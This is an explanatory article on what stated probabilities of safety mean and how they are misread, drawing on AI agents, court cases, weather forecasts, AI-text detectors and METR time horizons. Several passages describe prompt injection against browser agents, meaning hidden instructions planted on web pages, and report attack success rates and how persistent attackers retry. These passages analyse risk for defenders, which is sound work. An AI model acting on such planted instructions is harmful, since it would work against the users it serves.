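# What a stated probability of safe behaviour means, and how judges, engineers and regulators misread it

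## What kinds of number are offered as a probability of safety?

A probability of safety is a number that someone attaches to the claim that a system, a product or a person will do no harm, as in "this AI agent is 99 per cent safe". An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by itself, such as reading web pages or paying bills. Developers publish such numbers about their products, engineers have long computed them for brakes and alarms, and expert witnesses present them in court. The people who must act on them often have no training in statistics. Before doing any arithmetic, they have to work out what the number means, because the 99 in the example could be any of five different things.

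The number offered is often a rate counted in tests. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran an automated attacker against its browser agents. The attacker used prompt injection, which means planting instructions where the agent will read them, for instance in hidden text on a web page. With the company's newest safeguards on, 1.4 per cent of the attacks on the model Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. That figure is a percentage of attacks, and most web pages contain no attack, so it should not be rounded to "about 99 per cent safe". Anthropic wrote that a 1 per cent success rate "still represents meaningful risk". *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) advises testers to call such a result an observed frequency or a sample proportion and to avoid the word "probability", which encourages readers to generalise too far.

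The 99 might instead be a reliability figure for one component. Suppose the agent has a stop switch that works 99 of every 100 times an operator presses it. Engineers would say its probability of failure on demand is 1 in 100, and industrial safety standards set targets for such probabilities. This figure does not show how often the agent does something that calls for the switch, or whether the operator will notice in time.

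A system can also score a single output. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offers developers a moderation service that rates a text or image between 0 and 1 in categories such as violence; in its guide, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8. The guide describes the score as the model's "confidence" that the content belongs in the category, so "99 per cent safe" could mean that one message scored 0.01 for harm. The scores look like probabilities but "should not be interpreted as probabilities", according to earlier documentation quoted in a forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*. In another forum thread, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer could not see why the service had flagged an image that scored only 0.35 for violence, "under 50%". The developer seems to have expected the threshold, the score at which the decision changes, to be one half, but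 a designer can set it elsewhere.

Another kind of number expresses how sure an expert feels. She may have read the design documents and watched the agent at work, but she says 99 per cent without having counted anything. Such numbers can look much firmer than they are. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS Guide to Statistics and Probability for Advocates* (2019) gives the example of *People v Collins*, a case about a purse-snatching in Los Angeles in 1964. A mathematics professor multiplied six figures, including 1 in 10 for a partly yellow car and 1 in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car, to reach 1 in 12 million. An appeal court overturned the conviction, in part because the six figures were subjective estimates.

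Last, the 99 may be a confidence bound, as in "at least 99 per cent of tasks end without harm, with 95 per cent confidence". A confidence bound is a limit computed from test data by a method that is wrong in no more than a stated share of repeated tests, here 5 in 100. According to The Decoder's 2026 news report *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against browser agents running Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were independent draws from the situations that matter, this result would support, at 95 per cent confidence, an attack success rate below about 2.3 per cent. That is not enough to justify "99 per cent safe" in this sense.

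### Frequency, belief and the terms that go with them

The five numbers rest on two ideas of probability, frequency and degree of belief. A frequency is a count divided by a total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the simplest version as the share of actual cases in a class that have some attribute. If 1 task in 100 went wrong, the probability of a task going wrong is 1 in 100. Frequencies are poorly suited to single cases, because a coin tossed only once would have a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. A degree of belief is how sure someone is, and it can apply to something that happens only once or is already settled, such as whether this agent's code contains a particular fault.

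The two ideas differ most visibly when nothing has gone wrong so far. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that a frequentist may put the probability of a harm nobody has observed at 0, while a Bayesian, who starts from a prior degree of belief and revises it in the light of evidence, puts it above 0. If an agent completes 98 test runs without a failure, three correct calculations give three different figures for its safety. The the observed success rate is 100 per cent. A Bayesian who began by holding every possible failure rate equally plausible gets a 1 in 100 chance that the next run fails, hence "99 per cent safe". The 95 per cent lower confidence bound on the success rate is about 97 per cent.

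A reference class is the set of cases that a probability is a proportion of. Suppose the 100 tasks with 1 failure were 90 emails and 10 payments, and the failure was a payment. The failure rate is then 1 in 100 for all tasks but 1 in 10 for payments. People also belong to many classes at once. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a man's chance of living to 80 depends on whether he is classed as a man, a non-smoker or a philosophy professor, and counting cases is not enough to determine which class is right.

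Exposure is how often, or for how long, people use a system in the period that a risk figure covers. At 1 failure in 100 tasks, somebody who gives an agent 5 tasks a year should expect about one failure in twenty years, while an office that gives it 500 a day should expect about 5 every day. A rare event also becomes more likely over a longer period. Three aircraft crashed within eight days in July 2014. The Royal Statistical Society's guide reports a calculation by the statistician David Spiegelhalter that the chance of such a cluster was about 1 in 1,000 in any one eight-day window, but about 60 per cent over ten years.

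Conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another is true. If a die has landed on an odd number, the chance that it shows a 1 is 1 in 3, but if it shows a 1, it is certain to be odd. Mistaking the chance of A given B for the chance of B given A is an error that statisticians call the transposed conditional.

The base rate is how common something is in the relevant group before anyone considers the evidence about one case. Suppose 10 in 1,000 messages are harmful, and a filter flags 9 of those 10 and 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Only 9 of the 108 flagged messages, or 1 in 12, are harmful, even though the filter caught nearly all the harmful messages.

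Calibration means agreement between stated probabilities and results. If a system marks 100 answers as 80 per cent certain and 80 of them are right, its figures are calibrated at that level. Checking this takes many answers. A system that is right 80 per cent of the time could pass the check by marking every answer 80 per cent, but its user couldn't tell which 20 in 100 were wrong. The score would also need discrimination, which is the ability to separate the cases that turn out well from those that turn out badly. Calibration can also lapse when a model changes. OpenAI warns developers that rules built on its moderation scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the underlying model.

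### What a judge, an engineer and a regulator have to decide

A judge usually has to decide whether one past event happened. In *In re B (Children)*, a 2008 House of Lords case about child protection, Lord Hoffmann described the law as a "binary system in which the only values are 0 and 1". The court must find that the event happened or that it did not, and cannot find that it might have. In English civil cases, the value is 1 if the judge thinks the event more likely than not to have happened, a standard called the balance of probabilities.

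Suppose that a bank's AI agent has sent a customer's money to a stranger. The customer sues, and the bank answers that its agent is 99 per cent safe. Suppose the bank is right that the agent misdirects only 10 payments in every 1,000, and that customers themselves mistype the account number in another 2. Then 12 payments in 1,000 go astray, and the agent is to blame for 10 of them. The judge is deciding about a payment that did go astray, so her reference class is the 12. Before anyone has looked at the records of this payment, the odds are 5 to 1 against the bank, even though its figure is correct. In the UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of J (Children)* (2013), Lady Hale recounted Lord Hoffmann's similar reasoning that once it is clear that one of two people assaulted a child, a court cannot treat both as unlikely culprits.

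A number about the right event may still be of no use to a court. In the proceedings that led to the UK Supreme Court's *S-B (Children)* (2009), the trial judge found that one of the parents had injured their baby, but did not decide which. She put the likelihood at 60 per cent for the father and 40 per cent for the mother. These percentages expressed her degree of belief about something that had already happened. The Supreme Court called such percentages "positively unhelpful" where a judge has been unable to identify who did it, and sent the case back for a complete rehearing.

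The law also sets a different standard when judges make predictions about people. The same judgment, in a passage reprinted in Legal Action Group's *Fact-finding and future risk*, allows a court to protect a child if there is a "real possibility" of future harm, even one well below 50%. The more serious the feared harm, the smaller that possibility can be, so a court may act on a smaller chance that the child will be killed than that the child will miss school. The facts behind the prediction must still be more likely than not. A single percentage for "risk to the child" would not show whether the doubt concerned those past facts or the future harm.

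An engineer judges a design over all its future use. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, asks whether software is fit for its purpose in the setting where people will use it. She wants the required confidence to rise as failures become more serious and as a human becomes less likely to notice a problem and step in. A rate measured in tests can work very well for choosing between designs. In Anthropic's tests, 8.0 per cent of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded when the model ran without safeguards, compared with 1.4 per cent with the newest safeguards. An engineer can tell from these rates which version to ship without knowing how many attacks happen in the world. An online shop owner who wants to know how often the agent will go wrong next year also needs to know how many attacks to expect, and could be badly misled by the 1.4 per cent figure.

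Shaw wants engineers to record each value with its credibility (how far to trust it) and its provenance (where it came from). In her example, the record for a system's latency, the delay before it responds, can include a requirement of at most 10 milliseconds, a benchmark result of about 8 and an observation of about 9. Each value is labelled so that readers don't mistake the client's requirement for a measurement.

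Without such labels, a number may be meaningful only to the people who produced it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) concerns safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In one example scenario, an organisation accepts a new system because its "risk score" of 0.18, estimated from testing and field data, is below a threshold of 0.25. The scenario gives no reference class for either number. Staff who know what the score counts could perhaps use it to decide, but an outsider could equally read 0.18 as 18 failures in 100 uses, an 18 per cent chance of some failure during the year, or a point on a scale the organisation devised itself.

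A regulator makes rules for a whole class of products, most of which it has never examined and some of which don't exist yet. The European Union's 2024 AI Act prohibits some uses of AI, imposes duties on providers of high-risk systems, and sets no mandatory requirements for minimal-risk systems. It defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a probability alone cannot determine a product's risk category. An agent that sorts holiday photographs and an agent that helps a court interpret the law might each go wrong once in 100 tasks, but the Act lists only the court's use as high-risk.

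For a regulator, the event that a probability describes matters as much as the severity of the harm. Gasiola and colleagues observe that the chance of harm from one interaction with an AI system is usually low, while the chance that some interaction causes harm during the year is much higher, and they worry that companies will report whichever figure suits them. The bank's 1 in 100 was the chance that a single payment would go astray. If banks together send a million payments a year through agents of that type, about 10,000 will go astray. The regulator has to take that total into account, though the judge in the customer's case can ignore it.

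## A percentage of what, and over how many uses?

The bank in that example at least knew that its 99 per cent was a percentage of payments. People who hear a percentage often have to guess what it is a percentage of. Much of the research on these guesses concerns the chance of rain, which American weather forecasts have included since 1965.

In the autumn of 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means (*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, 2005). They offered three answers: rain in 30 per cent of the region, rain for 30 per cent of the time, or rain on 30 per cent of the days like tomorrow. They counted the third as correct, meaning that at least a trace of rain will fall on 3 out of 10 days that follow weather like today's. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose days,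 about a quarter chose time, and a few chose region. In the European cities, only a fifth to a third chose days, and time was the most common choice. When asked for the least appropriate answer, Europeans picked the correct one more than any other, and one person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd".

Someone who takes the percentage to refer to time or region believes that it will certainly rain and is unsure only when or where. That is a serious misunderstanding, but it made little difference to what people said they would do. Those who chose days said they would take an umbrella on a short errand at an average threshold of a 56 per cent chance of rain, compared with 54 per cent for those who chose time and 51 per cent for those who chose region.

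Gigerenzer and colleagues concluded that the public understands the percentage in a rain forecast but not its reference class, the set of cases it is a percentage of. Most people asked to explain a forecast in their own words restated the number correctly, for instance as "3 in 10". But a forecast for tomorrow concerns a single event and doesn't specify a class of cases, so listeners supply one. Some New Yorkers and Berliners thought that 3 in 10 meteorologists expected rain. Experience with such forecasts helped only slightly, perhaps because official explanations could be muddled too. The Dutch weather service's website, for example, explained a 30 to 70 per cent chance as both "possible" and "in some places". The researchers recommended that forecasters add a sentence stating what the percentage refers to.

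In *How to improve people's interpretation of probabilities of precipitation*, Juanchich and Sirota (2016) surveyed 1,337 people in the UK and the US and again found widespread misreading. About 3 in 10 took the forecast for a share of the time and 2 in 10 for a share of the region. The questionnaire itself may have contributed to the confusion, and in *Not as gloomy as we thought* (2019) the same two psychologists examined how it worded the correct answer. They asked 92 Americans to rate several readings of the forecast, and the correct one, "30% of the days like tomorrow", was rated the hardest to understand and imagine. When they replaced it with rain "according to 30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts", meaning a set of computer simulations, 67 per cent of those who picked one of the offered readings were correct, compared with 53 per cent for the old wording in an earlier study.

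Some of that gain may not be real. In the pilot study, 29 per cent of people took the new wording to be about the opinions of forecasters. The main study did not offer that reading as a separate answer, so people who held it could have chosen the correct option for the wrong reason. *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change* (Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig, 2020) reports results from a representative sample of 1,004 Germans. Only 23 per cent chose the correct answer, "on 30 percent of the days for which this forecast is issued", while 47 per cent chose the answer about area. Awkward phrasing cannot explain this result, because the correct answer was fairly plain. The share of people who misread the forecast evidently depends a good deal on who is asked and how, but it was not a small minority in any of these studies.

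Experts disagree too. Among 144 specialists at Germany's national weather service who answered the same question, 77 per cent chose days and 21 per cent chose the area. In *Through the Eyes of the Experts*, Stewart, Williams and colleagues (2016) surveyed 188 meteorologists and broadcasters, who defined the chance of rain in various ways and were highly confident in their definitions. Only 8 per cent thought that their profession used the term consistently. The American Meteorological Society, in its glossary entry *probability of precipitation (POP)*, defines the term for a specific point and period, and warns against confusing it with the chance of rain somewhere in an area.

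The misunderstanding can affect whether a patient accepts treatment. Gigerenzer and Galesic (2012), in *Why do single event probabilities confuse patients?*, describe a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that an antidepressant carried a "30-50% chance of developing a sexual problem". He meant that 3 to 5 of every 10 patients would report one. Many patients thought they would have a problem in 30 to 50 per cent of their own sexual encounters, and they became less anxious once he spoke of patients out of 10. Gigerenzer and Galesic then tested the phrase on 190 people in Berlin. Most of those aged 18 to 35 understood it as he meant it, but only about a third of those aged 60 to 77 did, and another third thought it referred to encounters. Skill with numbers made little difference in the older group. Among the younger people, 78 per cent of the more numerate and 65 per cent of the less numerate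 understood the phrase as intended.

### A chance mistaken for a share

People can misread election forecasts in a similar way, because a candidate's chance of winning and her expected share of the vote are both percentages but can be far apart. If many polls agree that she will get 55 per cent of the vote, she is very likely to win. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race as a vote share, a chance of winning, or both. They calculated that a 55 per cent share corresponded to an 87 per cent chance of winning. On average, people who saw the 55 per cent share expected the candidate to get 56.5 per cent of the vote, while those who saw the 87 per cent chance expected a landslide share of 64.6 per cent.

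Of the respondents who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6 per cent gave that same figure, to within a point, as the vote share. Such copying would raise the average by less than 3 of the 8 points, so the high number must also have raised the estimates of many people who did not copy it. Copying fell to 2.1 per cent among people who saw both figures, which suggests that printing the vote share next to the chance of winning prevents most of this copying. People who saw the chance of winning still tended to report it as much closer to 50 per cent than it was, and those who saw both figures did so more than those who saw the chance alone.

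In a second experiment, 1,171 people played a game in which voting for their team cost $1 and they won or lost $2 depending on the result. They voted less often as the stated chance of winning moved away from 50%. A stated chance of 70% rather than 50% lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points, whereas changes in the stated vote share had no detectable effect. This result held when the researchers left out players who misremembered the figures, so a percentage can change behaviour even among people who have not confused it with another.

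The percentage given by an AI-text detector, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, may be a share of the text or a probability, depending on the product. Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report?* defines the company's percentage as the share of qualifying text that a language model likely produced. Pangram, another detector company, likewise explains a score of 50 per cent as half the document. GPTZero's *How to Understand Your AI Scan Results* instead defines its percentage as the probability that a document belongs to a category, and warns users that "6% AI" does not mean that a machine wrote 6 per cent of the text. In the guide's example, a human article that ChatGPT had polished scored 4 per cent for "AI", 57 per cent for "mixed" and 39 per cent for "human".

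Suppose a student writes 90 per cent of an essay and pastes in the rest from a chatbot. A perfect Turnitin-style detector would show 10 per cent, while a perfect GPTZero-style detector would show 0 per cent for "AI" and 100 per cent for "mixed". A teacher who confused the two scales could accuse a student of having a machine write the whole essay, or overlook the pasted part. A score of "40% AI" is also different evidence on each scale. On the Turnitin scale, it means the detector attributes two-fifths of the text to AI, and the teacher can read those passages. On the GPTZero scale, it means a 40 per cent chance that AI wrote the whole essay and a 60 per cent chance that a person wrote at least some of it, and it does not identify any passage.

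The companies know about the ambiguity but have not always avoided it. Writing for GPTZero in *How the Best AI Detector Provides Interpretable Scores*, Adam concedes that a score of 50 per cent could mean an even chance that AI wrote the text or that AI wrote half of it, and presents separate scores for "AI", "mixed" and "human" as the solution. Yet GPTZero promises on a promotional page to suggest "what percentage of your text is likely to be AI-generated", which most people would surely read as a share of the text. Turnitin said in its *AI writing FAQs UK* (2023) that when it reported that AI had generated 40 per cent of a text, it was "98% confident" of that. The 40 is a share of the text, but the 98 could be a proportion of documents, sentences or something else. Chatbot users in a 2026 study also read a confidence percentage in several ways.

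### From one task to a thousand

A reader may know what a percentage counts but not how much use it covers. Gigerenzer and Galesic quote a US health agency's statement that condoms are "85-98% effective at preventing pregnancy". A woman could take the remaining 2 to 15 per cent as a proportion of sexual acts, of women, of condoms or of men who use them badly. Other websites explain that such figures count the women out of 100 who have an unplanned pregnancy in the first year of using a method. This definition gives both the reference class (women) and the exposure (one year). If the figure applied to each act, a couple would face a far higher risk over the year. The EU's AI Act allows the same doubt because it does not define the "probability" of harm.

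The step from one use to many takes a short calculation. Suppose that an AI agent has a 99.9 per cent chance of completing any one task safely, so that its chance of failure, p, is 0.001. The chance that it gets through two tasks safely is 0.999 × 0.999, provided that the result of one task has no bearing on the other. For n tasks it is 0.999 multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. Either the agent gets through all the tasks safely or it fails at least once, so the chance of at least one failure is

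1 − (1 − p)^n.

The chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 per cent, which leaves a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure. The average number of failures is one, but the chance of exactly one is only 37 per cent, and the chance of two or more is 26 per cent. The table gives the chance of at least one failure for other rates and amounts of use.

| Safe per task | 10 tasks | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
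|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If a system becomes ten times as reliable but is used ten times as much, the expected number of failures stays the same. An office that wants no more than a 1 per cent chance of any failure in 1,000 tasks needs an agent that fails about once in 100,000 tasks.

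*Understanding cumulative risk* (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2010) derives the same formula and applies it to two drugs, one with a 1 per cent yearly risk of a harmful side effect and the other with a 3 per cent risk. Over ten years these risks grow to 10 and 26 per cent, though the yearly difference looks negligible. Very few people can work this out unaided. The paper also describes earlier experiments in which Shaklee and Fischhoff asked people about the chance of avoiding pregnancy with various contraceptives. Only half the participants realised that this chance keeps falling the longer a couple relies on the method. Others thought it would stay the same or even rise.

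In experiments by Doyle, which McCloy and colleagues also describe, people read that a natural hazard would damage 5 in every 1,000 homes like theirs in a year. They then estimated the chance of damage over periods of up to 50 years. For hazards, 16 per cent of participants failed to see that the chance of at least one such event rises with time, and the figure for contraceptives was 28 per cent. Most of the others calculated an answer, but none of them used the correct method. Most commonly, they multiplied the yearly chance by the number of years, which gave some people answers above 100 per cent.

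These mistakes differ greatly in seriousness. The correct chance of damage over 50 years is 22 per cent. Multiplication gives 25 per cent, which errs on the side of caution and is good enough for deciding whether to buy insurance. Someone who thinks the chance stays at half a per cent is wrong by a factor of more than 40. *Narrative visualizations* (2025) notes that people underestimate accumulating risks on average, but that the average may combine many severe underestimates with slight overestimates. If so, a warning that "people underestimate cumulative risk" is true only of some people, who are also the ones who most need to see the total worked out.

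An agent's run of 1,000 safe tasks is a conjunction, meaning that every task must go right, and people also misjudge conjunctions that don't involve time. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) asked respondents for the chance that three independent events would all happen. That chance can't exceed the chance of the least likely event, but fewer than half the respondents consistently kept to this limit, and as a group they greatly overestimated the answer.

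People can also judge a risk to be smaller when they see it split into its causes or know that more people face it. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) describes a bias that other researchers had found in 13 experiments. People who learn that a flea bite carries a 58 per cent chance of infection judge infection less likely if they then learn how much each kind of flea contributes. *From group diffusion to ratio bias* (Price and Matthews, 2009) reports that people think themselves less likely to come to harm when more people face the same threat, even when they can see the probability. These results suggest that a company could make an unchanged failure rate seem smaller by listing its causes separately, or by mentioning that ten million other customers face it too.

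One way to help people is to do the calculation for them. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT) on Aeronautical Weather-Hazard Decision Making*, which concerns routing aircraft around storms, favours showing operators the chance of meeting dangerous weather at least once, because even experts who know that forecasts are uncertain misjudge the probabilities. McCloy and colleagues tried rewording the problem instead. In their two experiments, people made better estimates when the wording let them focus on the relevant subset of cases. Whether the numbers were percentages or counts out of 100 made no reliable difference.

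### Shared flaws and persistent attackers

The formula holds only if failures are independent, meaning that a failure on one task doesn't change the chance of a failure on another. Software can easily break this condition, because every copy of a program contains the same mistakes.

Suppose 1,000 offices each give one task to a copy of the same agent on the same day. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, independently of the others, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one office has a failure. Now suppose instead that the copies fail only if last night's update contains a fault that stops all of them, and that the chance of such a fault is 1 in 1,000. Each office still faces a risk of 1 in 1,000, and the average number of failures is still one. But the chance of any failure that day is now 0.1 per cent, and if one office has a failure, all 1,000 do. With independent failures,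 the chance of ten or more in one day would be about 1 in 9 million. The difference doesn't matter to a single office, but the second case could ruin a company that insures all of them.

A flaw can also affect one user every time and other users never. For example, 1 customer in 1,000 might have an account number in a format that the agent always misreads. Testers who try one task for each of 1,000 customers will find one failure, as they would expect with an agent that fails at random on 1 task in 1,000. But if each customer then gives the agent 1,000 more tasks, it will fail on all of them for the affected customer and on none for the others. For a customer who doesn't know which group she is in, the chance of at least one failure stays at 0.1 per cent however long she uses the agent. The formula therefore works only if 99.9 per cent is the chance of success on each of her tasks, rather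 than the share of customers for whom the agent works.

In these two examples the formula overstates the chance that anything goes wrong. Elsewhere, assuming independence makes a system look safer than it is. If one agent checks another's work and each independently misses 1 error in 1,000, both will miss only one error in a million. If they are copies with the same blind spot, the second check may add nothing. Election forecasters have made a similar mistake. Independent errors in separate polls partly cancel out, but polls can also share an error, for example by all reaching too few of one candidate's supporters. Westwood and colleagues write that a forecaster who does not allow for the full error in the polls, including shared errors, will exaggerate the favourite's chance of winning. They think this is why so many forecasts put Hillary Clinton's chance above 90 per cent in 2016.

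A failure rate measured on ordinary tasks can understate the risk from an attacker who chooses the inputs. A rate of 1 in 1,000 may come from one odd kind of web page that users seldom visit. An attacker who discovers that kind of page can send the agent nothing else, which raises the failure rate to nearly 100 per cent. He can also use the same page against every copy of the agent. If an attempt fails, he can try again, usually with little effort, and change his approach each time. His chance per attempt may rise as he learns, in which case the formula gives too low a figure. It gives too high a figure if a defence stops all his variations equally well, because a hundred attempts would then achieve no more than one.

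A reader of an attack success rate therefore needs to know how many attempts each counted attack included. Anthropic measured a rate of 1.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. If each counted attack were a single attempt, and attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 50 attempts. If each counted attack included 100 attempts, the same rate would be much more reassuring.

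## What does fifty per cent mean?

Repeated attempts help an attacker only if something that fails once can succeed the next time. Similarly, asking an AI tool the same question again helps only if the tool can get it right after getting it wrong, and a percentage alone does not show whether it can. Suppose a company says that its tax-advice tool has "a 50 per cent probability of being correct". This could mean at least four things. The tool may have an even chance of being right on every question. It may always be right about income tax and always wrong about inheritance tax, with half of the questions on each. Every answer may be half right. Or nobody may have tested the tool, and the company says "50 per cent" because it has no idea how often the tool is right.

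On a test of 100 questions, 50 on each tax, a coin-toss tool will get about 50 right, and its score will fall between 40 and 60 in about 96 per cent of such tests. The split tool will get exactly 50. The scores are practically the same, but a user can do very different things with the two tools.

If she asks all 100 questions again, the coin-toss tool will be right both times on about 25, wrong both times on about 25 and right once on about 50. When its two answers to a question conflict, she knows that at least one is wrong. If the split tool repeats its answers, she gets no such warning, and if she takes consistency as a sign of truth, she will trust its 50 wrong answers as much as its 50 right ones. Extra attempts also help more with the coin-toss tool, provided she can recognise a right answer, as a programmer can by running code.

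| | Coin-toss tool | Split tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers when she asks each question once | about 50 | 50 |
| Questions with at least one right answer in five attempts | about 97 | 50 |
| Right answers to the 50 income tax questions, asked once | about 25 | 50 |

The last row matters most to a user who can't check every answer. If she knows where the split lies, she can use the split tool for income tax, where it makes no mistakes, and ask an accountant about inheritance. She can't do this with the coin-toss tool, because about 25 of any 50 answers she picks out will be wrong. If she suspects that the split follows the topic, she can test this quickly by checking six answers on each tax. A coin-toss tool would get all six right on income tax and all six wrong on inheritance tax only about once in 4,000 tries. She could also find the split from a confidence score with good discrimination,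 which would be high for income tax and low for inheritance tax. If the questions are yes-or-no, the coin-toss tool is worthless, but she can get all 100 answers right with the split tool by reversing its answers on inheritance tax.

Real systems fall between these extremes. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), by October OpenAI's agents were completing an estimated 46 per cent of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The figure varied by kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model) to 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing the software that runs finished models. A researcher who applied 46 per cent to every task would trust the agents too little to monitor training runs and too much to write that software.

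If every answer is half right, the percentage measures the correct share of each answer, much as Turnitin's percentage measures a share of a text. For example, the tool might always give the correct tax rate and the wrong deadline. A marker who awards half marks will report 50 per cent, and one who counts only fully correct answers will report zero. A user who needs only the rate can rely on the tool every time, provided somebody tells her that the deadline is wrong.

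When nobody knows how often a tool is right, 50 per cent is a weakly held degree of belief. It justifies the same bet on the first answer as a 50 per cent figure established by thousands of tests, but it should change much faster as results come in. If the first ten answers are all correct, someone who began by treating every possible success rate as equally plausible should put the chance that the eleventh is correct at about 92 per cent, while someone who knows from thousands of tests that the tool is right half the time, at random, should still put it at 50 per cent.

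### "Fifty-fifty" as a way of saying "no idea"

Psychologists came across this last meaning in survey data. When several surveys asked people for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, suspiciously many answered 50. *Fifty-fifty=50%?* (Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, 1999) traced this "blip" to the way the surveys asked. When people had to come up with a number themselves, some wrote 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", an expression of having no idea. In both of the paper's studies, the blip vanished when people were given a scale with the possible answers marked on it. If those people had truly believed the chance was one half, they could have marked 50 just as easily.

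The wording of the question also affects how often people say "50". *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability* (Bruine de Bruin et al., 2000) used a large sample of adolescents and adults to compare questions about the risk to an individual with questions about the percentage of a population that would be affected. People said "50" less often when the question was about a population. This fits the experience of the psychiatrist whose patients understood him better once he spoke of patients out of 10, since a question about a population gives people a reference class and something to count. Children, less educated adults and people with weaker number skills said "50" more often than others, and people also said it more often about events they felt unable to control.

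Both studies inferred what people meant from the pattern of their answers, but Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked respondents directly. The 1,020 respondents estimated their chance of living or dying in the next ten years, then indicated whether their number was a good estimate or they did not know the chances. They were more likely to choose "don't know" if they had answered 50 than if they had given any other number. People with little education or weak number skills answered 50 more often because they were less likely to know the chances.

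The study also gives a reason to believe these explanations. A sensible estimate of one's chance of dying should be related to one's age and health. The numbers that people explained as "don't know" were less closely related to age, diseases and visits to specialists than the numbers they called good estimates. A survey that averages the two kinds of answer therefore mixes information with something close to noise.

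Specialists' numbers may need the same caution. In *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) devised two ways to estimate how many 50s in a set of answers are surplus and spread them over other values. They applied these corrections to judgments by experts in groundwater pollution and in bioremediation, the use of living organisms to clean up contamination. Such a correction can repair the overall distribution, but it can't identify which experts had no idea, so somebody has to ask them.

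A marked scale may also draw answers towards its middle. In a British study, *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, many people greatly overestimated the chance that an infected person with no risk factors would die, putting it at around 5 to 20 per cent. The researchers suspected that for many people an average risk "feels like" 50 per cent, or the middle of a slider, and they likened this to saying "50:50" to mean "I don't know". Some participants' written comments were consistent with this.

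All of this research concerns people who produce a number. People who receive one have a harder task, because "50 per cent" looks the same whether it comes from 10,000 trials or a guess. They can ask the speaker what would change the figure. A speaker who would move to 90 per cent after a few good results probably had very little evidence.

### METR's 50 per cent time horizon

Perhaps the most closely watched use of a 50 per cent success rate in AI is the chart of "time horizons" published by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. The chart has become an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, according to The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can do. A model has a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours if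 METR predicts that it will succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours.

METR works this out in several steps. Its suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled professionals attempt them against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29 per cent of the tasks there was no valid human time, and an expert's value stands in for it, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, typically eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Finally METR fits a curve for the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a human the time t:

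p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Fitting the formula means finding the h and β that best match the passes and fails. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon, the length at which the model should succeed four times in five, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In January 2026 METR published a list of common misreadings of the time horizon, written by one of the measure's main authors. The horizon measures how long tasks take a human, not how long an AI can work on its own, and the AI is usually much faster. Horizons also differ between kinds of work, though people often read them as applying to work in general. For tasks where a model has to read and operate a computer screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making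 coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Even the software tasks are self-contained and need no knowledge of an existing project, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new freelancer could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

A fifty per cent success rate also does not show whether the model succeeds half the time on every task, or always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a mixture of the two for GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore help with only about a third of these tasks. A user who could tell the three groups apart in advance would get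 far more from the model than one who knew only the horizon.

A model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so the horizon is not a line below which the model can do the work, though many readers take it as one. In March, METR estimated a 50 per cent horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Its 80 per cent horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes. On the curve through those two points, the model would still fail about 7 per cent of tasks that take a person ten minutes. That failure rate might be fine for a draft that somebody will read anyway. But according to the January list, some tasks where reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to spot are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 per cent or more.

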